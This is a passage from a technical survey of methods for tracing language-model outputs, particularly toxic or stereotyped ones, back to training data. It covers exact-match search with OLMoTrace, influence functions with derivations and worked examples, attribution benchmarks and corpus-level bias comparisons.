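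Longer matches can be just as uninformative if the phrase is a cliché. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think for a conference biography of himself. The model's reasoning included two false claims, that he co-founded the AI company Cohere and that he now works at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to somebody else's biography, and a phrase about the "societal implications of technology" to a passage on innovation. None of the documents it highlighted was related to Willison, who called the result disappointing.

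The biography phrase passed the tool's filter because the filter multiplies the frequencies of single tokens. Words like "entrepreneur" are fairly rare, so the product for eight words is tiny, and the formula would predict no matches. But the phrase is common because people write biographies to a pattern. Its actual count in the corpus is a better guide, and infini-gram can provide it in milliseconds.

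### Tracing a toxic or stereotyped output

If a model produces a twenty-token insult with an odd misspelling, and a search finds the same twenty tokens in a single forum thread, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence or a common cliché. The model probably learned the insult from that thread or from another version that an exact search misses, such as a copy with one spelling corrected.

A document that matches a model's output may itself be quoting something. In a demonstration by Liu and colleagues, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story that included "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace matched the phrase to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The phrase is a well-known line from one of the *Hobbit* films, so the fan fiction is probably one of many pages that repeat it. Insults spread in the same way, and some pages repeat an insult to condemn it.

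*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly this can mislead. The paper presents a search engine for ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte corpus used to train the multilingual model BLOOM. It examines a stereotype that earlier research had found in GPT-3, which continued the words "Two Muslims walked into" with violence in 66% of its completions. BLOOM's continuations involved guns or death in four of the ten completions sampled.

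When Piktus and colleagues searched ROOTS for the whole phrase, the longest matches came from research papers about this bias, which criticized the stereotype. They also searched for just "Two Muslims". Many of the passages from OSCAR, a part of ROOTS that comes from web crawls, mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia and academic papers were more varied. The second search probably comes closer to explaining the bias, but it compares how a group is described in different parts of the corpus rather than tracing one sentence to its source. Piktus and colleagues also gave no counts for this comparison.

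They also found that a model may fail to learn text that is in its corpus. BLOOM could recite Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which has at least 47 sources in ROOTS. It could not complete a less famous passage from *Macbeth*, which has at least seven, and made up an ending that doesn't occur in the corpus. A match therefore shows only that the model had a chance to learn the words.

The tool can also match text that the user supplied. If a prompt contains a slur and the model repeats it, a search for the response will find pages with the slur, although the model could have copied it from the prompt. A researcher should remove anything that the response repeats from the prompt before drawing conclusions from the matches.

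A search for a stock phrase finds too many matches. If a model writes that some group "are all the same", the phrase probably appears on many pages, including song lyrics and complaints about politicians. OLMoTrace would show ten of these pages at random, and a reader would learn almost nothing from them about why the model applied the phrase to that group.

### Why a paraphrase leaves no trace

Exact-match search may find no useful match when a model rewords a stereotype. If a model trained on the toy corpus writes "library staff prefer silence", it repeats the corpus's stereotype about librarians, but none of those four words appears in the corpus. A real corpus would contain all four words, but the search would return short fragments from unrelated pages.

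Experiments with program code suggest how quickly small changes defeat exact matching. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed variables and other identifiers in code, then used OLMoTrace and a rival method to look for the original. OLMoTrace did better on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On pieces of more than 15 tokens, it fell behind by 30 to 45 percentage points on a measure that rewards ranking the true source near the top. Each new name cut the match in two, and the short spans that remained occurred in many files. Swapping one nationality for another in an insult would break up the match in the same way.

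The largest published use of the method on a related kind of output found few long matches. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced 26,382 English answers that OLMo-2-32B gave to moral questions, and about 3.1% of the tokens were part of a verbatim match. Most of the matched text was in the model's reasoning, and only about 1% was in the final decision. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model generalized from many sources rather than reciting memorized judgments.

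The 3.1% depends heavily on the settings, because the researchers used OLMoTrace's filter, which discards most matches. Without the filter, most of the text would match something, as human writing does. The researchers also put correct and incorrect answers through the same filter and found nearly the same overlap in both. This comparison is better evidence than the 3.1% that the model wasn't getting answers right by copying them, but the model could still have learned the judgments from pages that worded them differently.

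The same study gives a reason to check the post-training data. Post-training documents make up only about 0.05% of the documents in the index but about 2.8% of those retrieved for English answers, roughly fifty times what their number would suggest. One likely reason is that post-training data consists largely of assistant-style answers, which tend to share phrases with a model's responses. A stock refusal or apology could match for the same reason, without revealing where the model learned the opinion that follows.

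### Whether a match is a cause

Liu and colleagues describe verbatim matching as "the most direct connection" between an output and the training data. They favor it largely for practical reasons. Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate each document's effect, take too much compute to run on trillions of tokens. A verbatim match takes seconds to find, and anyone can check it by reading the matching document. They also think documents that share wording with an output are likely to have influenced it, but they call this a heuristic and didn't test it.

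The same paper warns users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true. Hanna Hajishirzi, who was then at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

Ai2 was less careful in its announcement of Olmo 3. In a passage that Willison quotes, it promised that users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why". OLMoTrace can't show why, because it can't test what the model would have written if it hadn't been trained on the matching documents. Matching is still a reasonable place to start, because it can narrow three billion documents to a handful to examine.

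*TRACEALIGN* (2025) makes a stronger claim than OLMoTrace's developers do. It applies the tool to unsafe outputs and concludes that many of them are memorized forum posts. That may be true of long, distinctive passages, but some of its examples are drug doses, which are only a few tokens long and could appear in many medical texts. For an output about money laundering, the matches came from investigative journalism and reports on financial crime. Mendu and colleagues would probably have labeled such pages "topical" and kept them in the corpus. Deleting every page that matched an unsafe output would remove a lot of useful reporting and might not make the model behave better.

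### Larger indexes and looser matching

Infini-gram's index is larger than the text it covers, so searching raw web crawls with it requires a lot of storage. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the index to 44% of the size of the text by using the FM-index, a structure common in genetics. The FM-index stores a compressed, rearranged copy of the text and only some entries of the suffix array, then computes the others as needed during a search.

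This saves space but makes searches slower. Counting how often a short string occurs takes up to 0.4 seconds, and a string of 1,000 characters can take 25. The team indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine and put a search page online. The index includes the Pile and three raw Common Crawl releases from early 2025. A researcher could use raw crawls like these to check whether an insult missing from a filtered corpus was on the web to begin with.

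*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) is a search tool that can find a phrase even when its wording has changed. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words people use in similar ways. For the query "librarians like quiet", it would first list words with vectors close to that of "librarians" and keep those that occur in the corpus. It would then extend each one with words close to "like", drop any combinations that the corpus doesn't contain, and do the same for "quiet". It can also skip or insert a word. Dropping combinations early keeps the number of combinations manageable, and 95% of test searches over 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 0.28 seconds.

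The researchers used it to look for test questions that had leaked into training text. Out of 2,564 questions, exact matching flagged 338, and the looser search flagged 36 more. They checked those 36 by hand and found 29 real leaks, of which 18 were close variants of the original wording and 11 were the same problem with different numbers. In principle, the looser search could also find an insult that appears in the corpus with a different target.

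Matching words by the similarity of their vectors would also bring in more irrelevant text. A search for "olympics gold medalist" returned "olympic gold medallist", as it should, but also "olympics silver medalist", which means something else. Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors, so a search for a hateful sentence could return a friendly one. The method also compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States" or "librarians" with "library staff".

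Semantic search does not require similar words. An encoder model turns each passage of the corpus into one vector representing its overall meaning, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are closest to that of the output. This could connect "library staff prefer silence" with "librarians like quiet". In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) split the training data of Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs, into about 11 billion pieces and searched them this way.

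But semantic search always returns something, because some passage is always the closest, whereas an exact search that finds nothing shows that the words aren't in the corpus. The vectors also tend to represent a passage's topic better than its attitude. Yoneda and colleagues say this kind of search captures only "coarse topic similarity". An article attacking a stereotype could rank as high as one promoting it, much as the research papers did in the ROOTS search. Someone still has to read the results, and would learn only that they resemble the output.

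### Exposing toxic and private text

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make toxic, private or copyrighted text easier to find. Its last step ranks results by shared words, regardless of tone, so a user who asks a harmless question could see a snippet from an abusive page because it shares a phrase with the answer. Anyone can already download the corpus, but finding one person's phone number in trillions of tokens takes considerable effort without an index.

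The tool that Piktus and colleagues built for ROOTS shows passages of at most 128 words, so that nobody can easily rebuild the corpus from it. It also detects personal details such as email addresses and replaces them in the results with a visible mark, so researchers can tell that something private was there. This masking was necessary because the stored copy of OSCAR still contained details that the BigScience project had masked before training BLOOM. The detection relies on patterns and misses some cases. Dolma 3 would need similar protection, since Ai2 lists no step that masks personal information in the dataset's web pages.

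People whose details are in the corpus can also search for their own names to see what the model trained on. The ROOTS tool has a form for flagging a result, which is a first step towards asking for its removal. However, deleting a page from the corpus doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

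## Estimating which documents influenced an output

Exact-match search can't show whether a document influenced an output, and retraining a model like Olmo 3 without that document is too expensive. Influence functions estimate how such retraining would change the output, using only the finished model and its gradients. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues scaled them to large language models in 2023.

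### From retraining to a formula

The loss on a text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so likely text has a low loss. Write $\ell_j(\theta)$ for the loss on training document $j$ when the parameters are $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that make the average loss over all $n$ documents as low as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta).$$

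At the lowest point the gradient of $J$ is zero. Now give document $j$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimizes $J + \varepsilon \ell_j$ instead. The best parameters shift to $\theta(\varepsilon)$, where the new gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell_j(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives the direction of the shift:

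$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_j(\theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j(\theta^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. It measures how sharply the average loss rises when the parameters move away from $\theta^*$. In directions where the loss rises sharply, one document can't move the parameters far, because even a small move would noticeably raise the loss on the rest of the corpus.

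Removing document $j$ means changing its weight by $-1/n$, which moves the parameters by $H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j / n$. Multiplying by the gradient of $L$, the loss on the output, gives the effect on the output. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, define the influence score as

$$I(j) = \nabla L^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_j,$$

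and removing the document raises the loss on the output by about $I(j)/n$. This is an estimate of $\Delta(S)$, the effect of removing a set of documents, for a set with a single document in it. A positive score means that the document made the output more likely.

### An example with two parameters

Imagine a model with only two parameters, trained on 1,000 pages. The average loss curves sharply along the first parameter and gently along the second:

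$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output is the sentence about shy librarians, and the gradient of its loss is $(2, 1)$. The table compares three training pages. The plain product is the output's gradient multiplied by the page's gradient, without the Hessian.

| Page | Gradient | Plain product | Influence score |
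|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 2×3 + 1×0 = 6 | 2×0.1×3 + 1×2×0 = 0.6 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 | 2×0.1×0 + 1×2×1 = 2 |
| C | (1, −1) | 2×1 − 1×1 = 1 | 2×0.1×1 − 1×2×1 = −1.8 |

Page A has by far the largest plain product, but it changes the first parameter, and the other pages strongly counteract changes to that parameter. Page B has more than three times A's influence because it changes the second parameter, where there is little to counteract the change. Page C has a positive plain product but a negative influence score, which means the librarian sentence would become more likely without it.

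Removing page B should raise the loss on the sentence by about 2/1,000, or 0.002. This would make the sentence about 0.2% less likely, far too small a change to notice in the model's behavior. Any one document in a large corpus usually has a tiny effect, so ranking documents by influence means sorting billions of tiny numbers.

The formula is also accurate only for small changes. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 pages are copies of B, and every page contributes equally to the curvature. Adding up the scores predicts that removing all 500 copies would move the second parameter by 1. Retraining would actually move it by 2, because removing half the corpus also halves the curvature.

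### Fitting the formula to a large model

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. It may also have no inverse, because the loss can be flat in some directions, and the formula would then divide by zero. According to Heo and colleagues, researchers usually replace $H$ with a similar matrix that never has negative curvature, then add a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, which makes the matrix invertible.

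The choice of $\lambda$ can change which page scores higher. With $\lambda = 0.5$ in the example, page B's score falls from 2 to 1 and page A's barely changes. With $\lambda = 5$, page A overtakes page B, with a score of 0.4 against 0.18.

**EK-FAC** makes the curvature matrix small enough to use by ignoring interactions between layers and approximating each layer's curvature with two smaller matrices. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 34 million in total. EK-FAC combines them to get a set of directions in the layer's parameter space, then uses the average squared gradient along each direction as the curvature there.

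**Random projection** shrinks the gradients, which have one entry per parameter. At two bytes per entry, a gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so storing one for each of five million documents would take 70 petabytes. Multiplying each gradient by the same random matrix reduces it to perhaps a few thousand numbers. Dot products between the shortened gradients stay close to those between the full ones, and keeping more numbers reduces the error.

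Heo and colleagues analyze the training gradients to choose which directions to keep, then store little more than a plus or minus sign for each direction. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this cuts a gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes and takes about a quarter of a second per training example on one GPU. They tested the method on GPT-2, which is small enough to retrain many times. With 96 kilobytes per example, it predicted the results of retraining better than rival compression methods did with 1,536 kilobytes. Retraining OLMo 2 would have taken too much compute, so for that model they could only check that the compressed scores agreed with those from uncompressed EK-FAC.

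Storing a 116-kilobyte gradient for each of the roughly 1.26 billion different documents in the Dolma 3 mix would take about 146 terabytes, which a university could afford.

**TrackStar** combines random projection with a correction for curvature, and then scales every gradient to length one. If $u$ is a gradient after projection and correction, the score is

$$\frac{u_{\text{output}} \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_{\text{output}} \rVert \, \lVert u_j \rVert},$$

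which always lies between −1 and 1. In the two-parameter example (without the projection), page B scores 0.91. A page with the gradient $(0, 10)$ would have ten times B's influence, but TrackStar would also give it 0.91.

The scaling stops a few odd documents with huge gradients from topping the list for every output. But the scaled score no longer estimates $\Delta(S)$, because removing the page with the larger gradient really would have ten times the effect.

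### What one pass over the corpus costs

All these methods need a gradient for every document they score. Computing one takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to run the text through the model and four to work backwards to the gradient. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, this comes to

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{23}$$

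operations. Pretraining consists of the same calculation on the same text, so scoring the whole corpus once costs as much as pretraining the model. A researcher who stores the gradients can reuse them for other outputs, but only for that checkpoint.

Sampling makes this feasible. Computing gradients for 10.5 billion tokens takes about $4.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than a five-hundredth of the number for the whole corpus. A modern GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 300 hours for the sample and about 175,000 hours for the whole corpus. The surrounding work can take far more compute than the gradients. The largest study on Olmo 3 used a sample of this size and took about 37,000 GPU-hours, which included sorting the corpus into categories, scoring several benchmarks and checking the results.

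SFT and DPO datasets are small enough to score in full, which is one reason researchers often test these methods on fine-tuning data.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues applied influence functions to pretraining data in an influential early study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they scored 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text by its estimated influence on the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems.

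For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and the documents mostly differed from one question to the next. For the mathematical problems, the influential documents usually didn't contain the answer. Many of them demonstrated a method, such as a formula or code, and the same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type.

Harmful outputs might divide in a similar way, though Ruis and colleagues didn't test this. A model could learn a false rumor about a group from a few pages that state it, but learn to write contemptuously about that group from thousands of pages with no sentence in common.

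### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough influence study of Dolma 3 so far. It traces social reasoning, the ability to work out what people feel, want or will do next, and does not cover toxicity, bias or any other harm. It is still relevant because it shows what gradient-based attribution requires on a corpus this large.

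The team was able to classify 1.10 billion of the 1.26 billion distinct documents in the mix by topic and format, using 24 categories for each. This gave 576 bins, such as "Politics × Documentation" and "Social Life × Q&A Forum". They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, for a total of 5.68 million documents and 10.5 billion tokens.

They then compared four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests social reasoning, and ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning. The other two are parts of MMLU, one testing knowledge of the social sciences and the other knowledge of science and mathematics (STEM). This design separates a question's subject from the kind of thinking it needs.

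The scores came from TrackStar, with question gradients taken from Olmo 3 7B Instruct and document gradients from the base model. This choice makes practical sense because the documents belong to pretraining and the Instruct model is closer to what people use. But the derivation of the influence function takes both gradients at the same parameters, and post-training had changed the parameters. The scores are therefore an even less direct estimate of the effect of deleting a document.

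Matlin and colleagues averaged the scores in each bin, which gave every benchmark a profile of 576 numbers. The profiles of the two MMLU tests and ARC-Challenge correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. SocialIQA's profile correlated with theirs at no more than 0.21, according to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the team's page for the latest version of the study. Literature, social life, customer support and question-and-answer forums ranked high for SocialIQA, while documentation ranked high for the other three benchmarks.

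The most extreme bin was "Literature × Customer Support". Its average for SocialIQA was 16 standard deviations above the mean of all bins, while its averages for the other three benchmarks were below the mean. Its documents are short, averaging 245 words, and contain a lot of dialogue and often use "I" and "you". They may teach the model how people deal with each other. They may also score highly because their style happens to resemble that of SocialIQA's questions, which are short passages about people.

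The team took about the same number of documents from nearly every bin, although the largest bin in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. Each average in these profiles describes a typical document from its bin. A small bin could have the highest average and still contribute very little to the model, because the model saw so few documents from it.

### The unlearning check

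Retraining was not feasible, so the team used unlearning, which changes the parameters of a finished model to make chosen documents less likely. For each of the 24 topics, they made the base model unlearn the 200 documents with the highest influence on a benchmark and, separately, 1,000 random documents from the same topic. They did this three times per topic, for a total of 72 comparisons for each benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the influential documents than the random ones.

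| Benchmark | Extra accuracy lost, median (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

On SocialIQA, unlearning the supposedly influential documents clearly did more damage than unlearning random ones, even though the random sets were five times as large. The difference was weak or absent on the two MMLU tests. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage.

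This check tests the ranking of documents within a topic, so it supports the map of 576 bins only indirectly. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a later position paper from the same team, points out that a model can recover an ability it seemed to have unlearned, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge.

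The latest version of the study repeats the experiment on two other open-data models, Comma and DCLM-Baseline. The unlearning result held on both, but the map of influential bins differed by corpus. A researcher could therefore reuse the method on another model but would have to make a new map.

To trace harm this way, a researcher would replace the SocialIQA questions with toxic outputs, or with pairs of outputs that differ only in the group they describe. HCAI-Lab has published the stored gradients of the sampled documents, so nobody has to repeat the compute-intensive pass over them. But the sample contains only about one document in 220, so it would miss most of the pages that influenced a model's use of a rare slur.

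### Finding toxic examples in chat data

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on harmful text. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless chat conversations and fine-tuned models on the result. Each method then ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on a separate set of unsafe examples. A perfect ranking scores 1 on their measure, and a random one scores less than 0.01.

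In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe answers to unsafe requests, such as a refusal to write a racist joke. The table shows some of the results. WildGuard and Llama Guard classify text as harmful or harmless without using the fine-tuned model. Rep-Sim compares the model's internal states on two texts. LESS compares gradients for only a small set of added parameters.

| Method | Model | Without refusals | With refusals |
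|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | None | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | None | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Rep-Sim | Pythia 1B | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| LESS | Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| EK-FAC | Pythia 1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| Rep-Sim | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |

The attribution methods did reasonably well until refusals were added to the data. They then ranked many refusals as unsafe, because a refusal shares its subject and much of its wording with the refused request. Exact-match search has the same weakness. The performance of the two classifiers hardly changed.

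The comparison is somewhat unfair to attribution methods. The benchmark counts a ranking as correct if it puts unsafe text first, which is what a safety classifier learns to recognize. An attribution method should find whatever made the model behave badly, but if that was a harmless-looking conversation, the benchmark would count ranking it first as an error. Jiao and colleagues also retrained a model without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, and the new model behaved more safely. This is better evidence that LESS found examples that caused the unsafe behavior.

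LESS is slow even at this scale. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small model to predict gradient similarity directly from the text. On one of the DATE-LM datasets with refusals, using Pythia 1B, this model scored 0.646 in about two minutes, plus four minutes of setup. LESS scored 0.659 in 80 minutes, and BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses to order its results, scored 0.292. The small model does much worse on kinds of text it didn't see in training, so a researcher couldn't apply it to Dolma 3 as is.

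### Influence-guided detoxification

*IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to study toxicity that a model learned in pretraining. Coalson and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with the Pythia architecture on a billion tokens of web text, then used EK-FAC to score how much each document influenced toxic continuations of test prompts. Matlin and colleagues discuss this work at length in their position paper.

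Removing whole documents worked badly. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents and retraining the model reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the corpus reduced toxicity by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text and 13% worse on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

Common words such as "the" and "of", which appear in both toxic and harmless text, had inflated the document scores. So had single tokens with extreme scores in some harmless documents. Only the rest of the score came from passages that were actually toxic. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the gradients of non-toxic outputs, which cancels much of what all text has in common. They then looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens and selected about 2% of all tokens.

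They kept these tokens in the corpus but penalized the model during pretraining for predicting them. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. Penalizing the tokens they had picked with the 160-million-parameter model also reduced toxicity in the larger models, so a developer could run the compute-intensive scoring on a small model.

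This is the strongest result so far for influence functions on toxic output, but it doesn't show how much toxicity the selected tokens had caused. Penalizing a token teaches the model to avoid it, which is a stronger intervention than leaving it out of the corpus. Matlin and colleagues add that all the models trained on the same slice of web text, and that a classifier needing little compute might pick equally useful tokens once the compute for EK-FAC is counted. The experiment does explain why deleting pages can have less effect than expected. Most of a page that contains an insult is ordinary text, and the page's score combines the influence of both.

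### Why word matching sometimes wins

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether gradient methods trace outputs better than simple word matching. BM25, a word-matching method, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates why, using a test that can change one factor at a time.

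They invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents containing these facts. The model could have learned these facts only from those documents, so they knew which documents had influenced its answers. They varied the number of documents per fact and sometimes added distractors, which looked like the test question but concerned a different function.

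TRAK, a gradient method that relies on random projection, found about 90% of the right documents with one document per fact, but less than 10% with 50 documents per fact. The share found by EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When distractors were added, TRAK found almost none of the right documents. BM25 did well throughout because every invented function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the right documents.

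BM25 performs best when the question and its source share rare words. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage in another part of DATE-LM by swapping names in the training documents, for instance Microsoft for Google. On Pythia 1B, BM25 then found 31% of the right documents in its top 50, and LESS found 50%. BM25 would therefore be better suited to tracing a copied insult with an odd misspelling than a stereotype restated in new words.

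The two approaches may also measure different things. In the TrackStar paper's tests on factual questions, BM25 was better at finding documents that stated the answer. But training the model a little further on TrackStar's top documents raised the probability of the answer about twice as much as training it on BM25's, although many of TrackStar's documents didn't state the answer. A page about other scientists born in Warsaw, for example, might make "Warsaw" a likelier answer to a question about Marie Curie's birthplace.

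Yu and colleagues traced much of the gradient methods' trouble to the way they score a document. The evidence for a fact usually sits in a few tokens, and the usual score averages over all of them. Training makes this worse, because the model comes to predict exactly those tokens with confidence. If it gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1-p$:

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}, \qquad L_{\text{log-odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

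When the model predicts a token with 99% probability, the token's loss gradient is only a hundredth the size of its log-odds gradient. At 50%, it is half the size. So the better the model has learned a fact from a document, the less that document stands out in gradient-based influence estimates.

Two remedies are to use the log-odds loss and to count only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distractors, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Counting only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, using the log-odds loss raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

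The log-odds loss also helped in a retraining test on a different set of facts. When the team retrained the model without the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest, accuracy fell by 30% if the ranking used the usual loss and by 46% if it used both remedies. For TRAK, the log-odds loss alone increased the drop from 8% to 40%, and counting only the top tokens added little. All these tests used single-token answers that the model learned in fine-tuning, so nobody knows how well the remedies work for a paragraph of abuse learned in pretraining. But an insult under a recipe is only a few dozen tokens on a long page, so averaging would hide it.

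### Errors that depend on how the model trained

Other researchers doubt that influence functions suit language models at all. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that they consistently perform poorly. According to Kachler and colleagues, the paper attributes this partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. The derivation of influence functions also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but developers of large models stop well before that.

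Trajectory-based methods avoid this assumption by following the training run itself. Suppose the model trained on document $j$ at step $t$ and training ended at step $T$. The estimated effect of leaving the document out at that step is

$$\eta_t \, \nabla L(\theta_T)^{\top} \left[ \prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_s H_s) \right] \nabla \ell_j(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_s$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at step $s$, $H_s$ is the Hessian at that step and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product in the middle describes how later training changes the document's effect. With a learning rate of 0.01 in the two-parameter example, each later step multiplies the effect by 0.9 along the first parameter and by 0.995 along the second. After 100 more steps, almost nothing remains of the effect along the first parameter, but 61% of it remains along the second.

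This formula assumes plain gradient descent, but almost all language models are trained with a more complicated method, AdamW. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by retraining small models with single examples left out. For GPT-2 at one typical setting, the standard estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the true effects. A formula corrected for AdamW raised the correlation to 0.73.

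The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the amount of training still to come. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned, the corrected estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual values at the lowest learning rate, but only 0.28 at the highest. Pretraining lasts far longer than any of these tests, so if the pattern continues, the method would be least reliable for documents that appear early in a run of trillions of tokens.

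Different methods also pick out different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings or shared words, across seven fine-tuned models. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well on how to rank the training data, but agreement between types was low and varied by task. A researcher who reports the ten most influential documents behind a toxic output would probably have reported different ones using another type of method.

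### Whether averages are more reliable than single scores

Matlin and colleagues accept much of this criticism. In the Olmo 3 study, they say that scores for single documents are too noisy to interpret but that averages over many documents are stable. If the errors in the scores were random and independent, averaging 10,000 scores would make the error a hundred times smaller. The SocialIQA result supports their view, since the highest-scoring documents mattered as a group even though nobody could confirm the influence of any one of them.

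Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the documents share. In the DATE-LM test, gradient methods misidentified refusals as unsafe text because the two look alike. Averaging the scores of 10,000 refusals would give a very stable result, but it would be no more accurate. In their position paper, Matlin and colleagues also acknowledge that adding up document scores doesn't give the effect of removing the whole group, as with the 500 copies of page B. The unlearning check worked for only one of the four benchmarks, which also suggests that averages aren't dependable in general.

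A study of toxic outputs would need a stricter comparison than random documents on the same topic. Suppose forum threads full of ethnic insults receive high influence scores. Unlearning those threads should reduce the model's insults more than unlearning an equal number of threads that quote the same insults to condemn them. If both sets had the same effect, the high scores would reflect the subject of the output rather than the source of its hostility.

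## Comparing the make-up of a corpus with the model's biases

Researchers can also study a bias by measuring the same property in the corpus and in the model's answers and checking whether the two agree, as in the librarian example. This takes far less compute than influence functions because it needs only a sample of the text and no gradients, but it doesn't trace the bias to any single document.

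### How the comparison works

Suppose a researcher labels the gender of the nurses, carpenters and other workers in a random sample of the corpus, and in stories that the model writes about the same occupations. Occupation $i$ then has two numbers, the share of women in the text, $x_i$, and the share in the stories, $y_i$. The Pearson correlation measures how closely they rise and fall together:

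$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if there is no linear relationship.

The correlation doesn't measure differences in the overall share of women. If that share were 20 percentage points higher in the stories than in the text for every occupation, $r$ would still be exactly 1. The correlation is calculated from one point per occupation, so labelling ten times as many pages makes each $x_i$ more precise but doesn't add any points.

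### Political leaning in three model families

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of this kind. It compares the political opinions of three open models with their training text. The September 2026 version covers Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B. The team chose these models because their corpora share no named dataset, whereas Olmo 3's corpus shares seven with Marin 8B's and seven with SmolLM3's.

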